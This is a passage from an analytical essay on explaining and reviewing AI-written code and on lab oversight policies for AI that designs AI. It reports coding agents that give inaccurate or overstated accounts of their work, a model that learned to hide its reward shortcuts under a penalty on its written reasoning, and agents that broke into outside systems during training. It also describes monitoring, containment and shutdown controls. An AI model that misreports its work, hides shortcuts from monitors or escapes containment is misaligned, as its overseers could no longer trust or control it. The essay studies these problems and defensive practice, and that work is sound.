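| several classes | GPT-4 | 28.4% |
| several classes running in parallel threads | GPT-4 | 17.3% |
| human-written solutions to programming problems | GPT-4 | 49.3% |
| the same human-written solutions | GPT-5.2 | 85.3% |

Some of the failed explanations were correct but too vague to show the change. Others described the original program. In one case, the researchers took a function that returns the first item in a heap, which is always the smallest, and made it return the last. GPT-4 explained both versions as returning the smallest item. In another, they deleted the line that moves an index forward in a well-known sorting method, but GPT-4 still described the index moving forward.

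GPT-5.2 made far fewer mistakes, and later models may make fewer still. But in nearly half the cases it got right, it called the change a bug or an error, which suggests it was partly comparing the code with a familiar standard version. This comparison would help less with machine-found code, which may have no standard version. A model that relies on familiar patterns might well call the `mov edx, edx` in STOKE's multiplication routine redundant, although the routine needs it.

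### Reports by coding agents

An agent's report covers what the agent did as well as how the code works, and the reader usually hasn't watched the agent work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of those sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

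Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. Most (69.3%) overstated how well the work had gone. Another 12.4% were faulty technical explanations, and in more than half of those the agent had presented a guess about a cause as a fact. In one session, a program played no sound. A helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio, and the agent's final report stated that it "doesn't carry audio data". The replacement code compiled, but that was no evidence of what had caused the silence. Wrong explanations may be more common than 12.4% suggests, because users have to notice a mistake before they can object, and a wrong reason for working code is easy to miss.

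In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate, with only 1.7% of 23,247 code changes proposed by agents having descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. When they classified a smaller set of mismatched descriptions by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was describing changes the agent hadn't made. But the 1.7% comes from an automatic score based on the length of the description, the types of file it mentions and the kind of task. In a check against human judgments, the score missed 45% of the bad descriptions, and it doesn't measure whether a stated reason is right. The 37% is the better guide for anyone relying on individual claims.

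Reports also leave a lot out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions and found that the average report referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. Someone who reads such a report to learn why the code looks as it does may get the reason for a design that the agent abandoned.

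Using another model to check the report helps, but the result depends on how one asks. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small Claude model decide whether the record supported each of 99 claims. It accepted 67% of them, while a person accepted 36%. GPT-6 Astra caught 87% of the unfaithful claims when Yang and colleagues gave it a list of the kinds of mistake they had found, but 60% when they only asked it to look for unfaithful claims. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models misjudged code more often when they had to explain their verdicts and suggest corrections.

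### Rewarding the explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out the real reason for a piece of code. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

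According to the model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this was a small run, separate from any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If that reflects the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, since 1.26 × 36.4 is about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts was about as frequent at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty stopped this discussion, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

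A search that scored explanations on how convincing they sound could have a similar effect, because a smooth account of a bad edit would score higher than an honest one. Yet convincing prose does little to help the reader. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting an explanation in more fluent language barely helped a second model predict the first model's behavior.

### Testing an explanation

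An explanation of code has consequences for what would happen if the code or its inputs were different, so a reader can test it without trusting whoever wrote it:

1. **Change something.** Pick a line or a constant and write down what the explanation implies will go wrong, and for which inputs. Then make the change and run the code. Include a change that should be harmless.
2. **Find the inputs that matter.** List the inputs that the explanation treats as special cases. Run the original and changed code on these and on many others, and look for failures that the explanation didn't lead you to expect.
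3. **Let someone else modify the code.** Give a second person the code, the explanation and a new specification that calls for a small modification. Check the result on every input or with a solver if possible.

The derivation of the constant for division by 10 met the second requirement by giving 2,863,311,539 as the first input for which the halved constant produces a wrong answer. The argument about L and t met it by singling out ties.

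The tester should also measure how well people predict failures without the explanation. If a programmer can predict every failure from the code alone, their predictions can't be used to judge the explanation. This matters even more when a model replaces the second person, because it can work from the code or its own knowledge instead of the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes. One remedy is to give some participants a deliberately wrong explanation. If they do as well as participants given the real one, they weren't using the explanation.

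Explanations can do poorly in such comparisons. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that two models' explanations of their own behavior didn't help other models predict how the first two would respond to altered inputs. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), models repaired faulty programs more often when they had a good explanation of the fault, but a poor explanation could be worse than none.

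An explanation is easier to test if a computer can run it. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes a system that expresses its explanation of a bug as conditions and tests. By running these, the system corrected some wrong explanations and discarded others before anyone saw them.

These tests can show that an explanation gives the reason the code works, but they can't show where a constant came from. Dual_EC_DRBG would have worked equally well with a new Q, whether or not anyone knew e. A reader judging a claim about origin has to rerun the derivation and ask how many other derivations the designer could have used.

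### The test applied to signum

Massalin's explanation of signum, the four-instruction program that returns the sign of a number, is a good one to test because a careful human wrote it and it is almost right. It leaves out only that the third instruction, negx, also subtracts the carry left by the instruction before it.

The explanation fails the first test because it implies that neg, which ignores the earlier carry, would work too, but the program with neg is wrong for $-2^{31}$. It fails the second because it doesn't treat that input as a special case. A fuller explanation that mentions the earlier carry passes both. It also gives readers a reason to check the carry flag's value just before negx runs, which matters for the third test.

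Now ask a second programmer for a program that returns 1 for any nonzero number and 0 for zero. The sign is no longer needed, so someone who relies on Massalin's explanation could delete the first two instructions, which find it, and clear d1 instead:

```
clr.l   d1        set d1 to 0 and leave the carry flag alone
negx.l  d0        replace d0 with 0 - d0 - carry
addx.l  d1,d1     add d1, and the carry flag, to d1
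```

This works for every nonzero number. But if d0 is zero, the answer depends on the carry flag left by earlier code. If the flag was 1, negx computes 0 − 0 − 1, borrows and sets the flag again, and the program returns 1 for zero. A tester who always starts with the flag at 0 would never see the mistake, even after trying all 4,294,967,296 inputs. A programmer with the fuller explanation would see that nothing now controls the earlier carry and would use neg, which ignores it. Ignoring the carry is correct here but wrong in the original program.

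## Choosing what to require of AI systems that design AI

Testing Massalin's explanation of signum required a second programmer and several rewrites of a four-instruction program. An AI company can't do that for every change its models write. AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). According to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), Anthropic's main code repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Reading 30,000 changes a day for 20 minutes each would take 1,250 people working full-time. Companies therefore have to choose which changes need an explanation and which need only a test or a proof.

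### Matching the evidence to the artifact

The choice depends on what a change affects and on whether anyone can state exactly what it should do. Here are five kinds of change that an AI system might make to another AI system:

| Change | Does a full specification exist? | What a reviewer most needs to know | Evidence | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel | nearly: the calculation it replaces, plus an allowed rounding error | whether the results are right for every input, and whether it saves time in use | a proof or varied tests against the old code, and timing against a strong baseline | whether small errors add up over a long training run |
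| data filter | only for simple properties, such as length | what it removes | samples of removed documents, and counts by topic and source | what the model fails to learn as a result |
| optimizer | for one step, but not for the trained network | in which settings it helps | repeated runs at several sizes, with every rival well tuned | often, why it helps |
| architecture change | only for the shapes of inputs and outputs | whether the gain lasts at full size, and whether people can still monitor the model | training runs of increasing size, and monitoring tests | how the full-size model uses the new part |
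| training recipe | no | what behavior it rewards | a study of which answers score well, and tests of the trained model | behavior in situations nobody tested |

A kernel comes closest to a sorting routine, but its specification leaves a gap by allowing some rounding error. A test that accepts errors of up to 0.001 will pass a kernel that always rounds down as well as one that rounds in both directions. Over 10,000 additions, errors of 0.001 add up to 10 if they all go the same way, but typically to about 0.1 if their directions are random.

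A data filter decides which documents a model will learn from, and its code may be a single line:

```
remove the document if more than 30% of its characters are not letters
```

A programmer might write this filter to remove junk such as broken menus. But 10 of the 14 characters in `f(x)=3x^2+2x-1` aren't letters, so the filter would also remove pages of algebra and a good deal of computer code. Someone could understand every word of the filter without realizing this, but would probably notice it after looking through 50 of the removed documents.

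The question about monitoring is easy to overlook when the change is to a model's architecture. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor, and considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat in its reasoning. An architecture that let a model do more of its reasoning before writing anything might score higher on performance tests but leave monitors less to read. Reviewers would not see this problem in the code or the score.

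Training recipes are the hardest to judge, because a recipe combines the data, the optimizer and the rewards, and people care only about the model it produces. Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. An engineer could have read the penalty's code, but would have needed some idea of how models respond to penalties to predict that it would teach the model not to mention its shortcuts.

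### Is it enough that people could read the code?

Novikov and colleagues chose readable code over a neural network for Google's scheduling rule, partly because engineers could debug it and predict what it would do. Readable code also lets engineers compare two versions of a file, restore the old one, and search for gross faults such as a deleted safety check. They can do these three things even if nobody has read most of the code or knows why it works.

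Anthropic's Claude Code team, which builds the company's coding agent, relies heavily on this. Wang calls whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. Before anyone proposes a change, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the first one's work. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Employees use the new version before customers do, and the team can quickly undo it.

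The team tries to minimize human review time without causing more reverts (changes that engineers later undo) or incidents. Between June and September, the number of changes it accepted more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the process works for a product whose faults annoy users. The number of reverts may still have risen, since doubling the number of changes and cutting the revert rate by 40% would produce 20% more reverts.

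It is weaker evidence about training code. A revert shows that somebody noticed a fault, but a model that has learned something undesirable may not crash or produce an error message. Reverting also loses much more work. Suppose a faulty reward enters a training run on day 10 and someone notices on day 60. Restoring the old line doesn't remove what the model has learned since, so the team has to return to a copy of the weights from day 10 and lose 50 days of training.

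Another objection is that all the automated reviewers are the same model. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) examines 51 cases in which a different model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The other model found a serious bug in 29 of them. The post doesn't report how many bugs a second review by Claude would have found, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from reviewing the change again. The result does show that a single AI review often misses serious bugs.

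Teams used to review code partly to spread knowledge of it among their members. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code, and mentions one change that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Large human teams don't have anyone who knows all the code either, but in Naur's account somebody on the team could explain each part because somebody had written it. When one agent writes a part and others review it overnight, there may be nobody who can explain it.

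### Proofs, reasons and tests of the finished model

Ye and colleagues required their agents to prove that each faster function always gave the same result as the original. Where such a proof is possible, a reviewer can skip most of the reading and check that the theorem is the right one and that the proof checker accepted the proof. Only people who want to modify the code need to understand why it is faster. This approach works for compiler rules, sorting routines and many parts of a kernel.

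A proof is not enough when the specification covers only a small part of what people want. An agent could easily prove that the one-line filter removes every document with more than 30% non-letters and keeps all the others. The proof would be correct, but a model trained on the remaining documents would still learn less algebra. Similarly, a proof that an optimizer converges guarantees that training settles down, but not that the resulting network is good.

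Herrmann and Pallez test interpretability by whether users can predict a method's results, so readable code alone is not enough. For training code, a useful reason for a change has to let people predict something about the trained model, as the reason for adding the scaling factor to Karpathy's attention code did. If the only evidence for a change is a better score, nobody knows whether to keep it when the model or the data changes.

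In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and expects it to be hard to match those industries' rigor, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior. A safety case argues that a training run won't cause serious harm. It could succeed even if nobody knew why the optimizer worked, for example by showing that the model can't reach the internet and that monitors can stop it, and it could fail even if everyone understood the run's code.

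Many engineers would object that giving reasons takes too much effort and that tests of the trained model matter more. There is precedent for their view, since gated layers spread through the industry without a settled explanation. They could add that testing a model takes the same effort however many changes went into it. If 120 changes produce one new model, one set of tests covers their combined effect, including any interactions that 120 separate explanations would miss. OpenAI's policy reflects this approach. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) describes a mandatory alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, that OpenAI introduced for its model Astra before employees could use it more widely.

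The objection is right that testing the model should take priority over explaining the code, because even a convincing explanation of every line would not protect against a dangerous result. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. The trick was at least visible in the code of the kernel that returned its input unchanged, whereas a trained model that had learned to recognize a test would have no such line to find. Understanding the code also helps testers decide what to test. For example, anyone who knew why the one-line filter removed a page would test the new model on algebra.

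Requiring a reason for a change is worthwhile when ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a fault, when the change would be hard to undo, or when people plan to reuse it at a much larger scale. Changes to data, rewards and architecture often meet all three conditions, while a faster kernel with a proof of correctness meets none of them.

### How much reading and explaining would cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems make 120 accepted changes a day to a laboratory's research code. A person takes 20 minutes to read a change and 4 hours to explain it well enough to predict what would break if somebody altered it. Reading all the changes would take 40 hours a day, or five people working eight-hour days, and explaining them all would take 480 hours, or 60 people.

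Sorting the changes by risk brings the total much closer to the cost of reading:

| Kind of change | Number a day | What a person does | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faster code with a proof that it matches the old code | 60 | checks the specification | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| displays, logging and other tools | 48 | reads the change | 20 minutes | 16 hours |
| data, optimizer, architecture and rewards | 12 | explains the change | 4 hours | 48 hours |
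| all | 120 | | | 69 hours |

The laboratory now needs nine people instead of 60. They spend most of their time on the 12 changes that can affect what the model learns, so the total depends mainly on the number of such changes. If 12 of the changes in the middle row also needed explaining, the total would rise to 113 hours.

The savings also depend on sorting changes correctly. If one in ten changes to data, optimizer, architecture or rewards were put in another row by mistake, about 36 a month would go through without an explanation. Labels aren't a safe guide. For example, a new line of logging code that picks a random example to display uses up a random number, which may change the order of all the training examples that follow. A more reliable check is to train a small model for a few hundred steps with and without the change, using the same random seed and deterministic arithmetic. If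 the weights differ in even one bit, the change belongs in the bottom row. This check can still miss code that acts only later in training.

Now suppose the laboratory decides that explanations are too expensive and tests each of the 12 changes instead. One test measures how often the model admits a mistake, which it does 90% of the time at first. The test can detect a fall of one percentage point. Each change lowers the rate by a thousandth of its current value, which is less than a tenth of a point, so every change passes. After 30 days and 360 changes, the rate is

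$$90\% \times 0.999^{360} \approx 63\%$$

This is close to a worst case, because all the changes push in the same direction. If each were equally likely to raise or lower the rate, they would mostly cancel out, and the rate would typically end up within about two points of where it started. But a search keeps the changes that score well, so if models that bluff score slightly better, it will favor changes that make the model bluff.

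The laboratory could catch the decline without explaining anything by comparing each new model with the original instead of the previous one. The decline would then pass one point at the twelfth change, at the end of the first day. This works only for behavior the laboratory measures, and it doesn't identify the cause. Undoing any single change would make no visible difference, and undoing half the changes would recover only about half the loss. A reviewer who had asked why the scores were rising, and found that the grader preferred confident answers, could have fixed the grader.

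Employees already lack time to read everything their AI agents write. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now build tools that summarize and monitor the agents' work, which saves reading time but makes them rely on another program to choose what they see.

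### What the laboratories require

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life cycle into research, employee use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models keep trying to break out. It monitors everything these models write. The controls are strict partly because a training run involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

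A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher's program has no way to stop. OpenAI can therefore stop the output even if nobody has read the research code, which is useful when an agent may have written it.

Before employees can use a model outside the contained environment, it has to pass tests of alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of earlier coding work to see how the new model tends to behave. Outside the contained environment, the model can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent to turn on a tool that refers risky actions to them. The tool examines what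 an agent is about to do, which is easier to judge than whether a new training method is a good idea.

OpenAI has also given four outside organizations access to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks.

Anthropic's plans put more emphasis on time. In September, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article, summarizes them:

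- Developers would assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use.
- Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access like that of employees.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models above certain capability thresholds could go ahead only with matching gains in safety and security.

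None of these principles requires anyone to explain why an AI-written change works, although a risk assessment could require an explanation or an evaluator could ask for one. The waiting period comes closest to such a requirement, because it gives people time to examine a new model before it starts changing its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic will wait 14. Fourteen days include ten working days, enough for one person to explain 20 changes at four hours each.

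The wait also lets older models keep improving the next one, so unexplained changes can accumulate while people study the new model. METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. But Anthropic can use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and could spend some of that time having it explain changes its predecessors made. People would still have to test those explanations.

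Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate and thinks the companies should stop altogether. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that a dangerous level of capability is six generations away, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei calls the 14-day period a first small step and an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it.

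Both companies have also paused work this year:

| Company | What it paused or delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, with no end date | a model had broken into another company's systems, and Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | training and evaluation of its most capable models | an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network |
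| Anthropic, November | pretraining of its next model, until January at the earliest | to improve safety and security, with no incident behind the delay |

The August details come from Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. In the September case, monitors detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the work took another two and a half hours. The companies paused because of what a model had done or might be able to do, or because they wanted better protection first. None of them paused because it had a training method it couldn't explain.

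These policies therefore mostly require tests, containment and monitoring. The only reasons they require are reasons to believe that a model is safe. These priorities are sensible when a model can attack the systems around it. But they leave each research team to decide how much it needs to know about why its own methods work, and a team under pressure to improve a score has little incentive to spend four hours trying to understand a change that has already raised it.

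### Limiting automated research to readable code

A laboratory could require its AI systems to change other AI systems only by writing code that people can read. An investigator could then find out exactly which data a run used and which checks an agent had switched off, restore an earlier version, and rerun the training with one change removed. Outside evaluators could do the same without trusting the agent's own report. The rule would also be easy to follow, since language models already write most of their research code in ordinary programming languages, with sensible names.

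For the same reason, the rule wouldn't exclude much. Massalin's signum satisfies it, as do Muon's three tuned coefficients and the filter that removes algebra. If the laboratory tightened the rule to require that a reader be able to predict the results, it would also have to exclude gated layers and many other methods that people invented.

Nor does the rule reach the trained weights, where most of a model's behavior comes from. An agent might replace the old filter with this one:

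```
keep the document if quality(document) > 0.7
```

Anyone can read the line, but `quality` may be a neural network with a billion weights that another AI system trained. The rule would have allowed the line even though it brings that network's unreadable judgment into the training process. Training data can cause a similar problem. A one-page program can use a model to write a million documents, and what the next model learns depends far more on those documents than on the program. If the documents differ, two runs of the same program can produce models that behave very differently.

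Amodei lists "how well we can look inside it" as one factor in whether developers lose control of a model. Until people can look inside models reliably, a rule requiring readable code needs three additions. The laboratory would have to record which trained networks a program calls and which version of each. It would have to test those networks separately, on documents that the agent didn't choose. It would also have to keep any data that a model wrote, so that someone who found strange behavior in the next model could check what that model had learned from.
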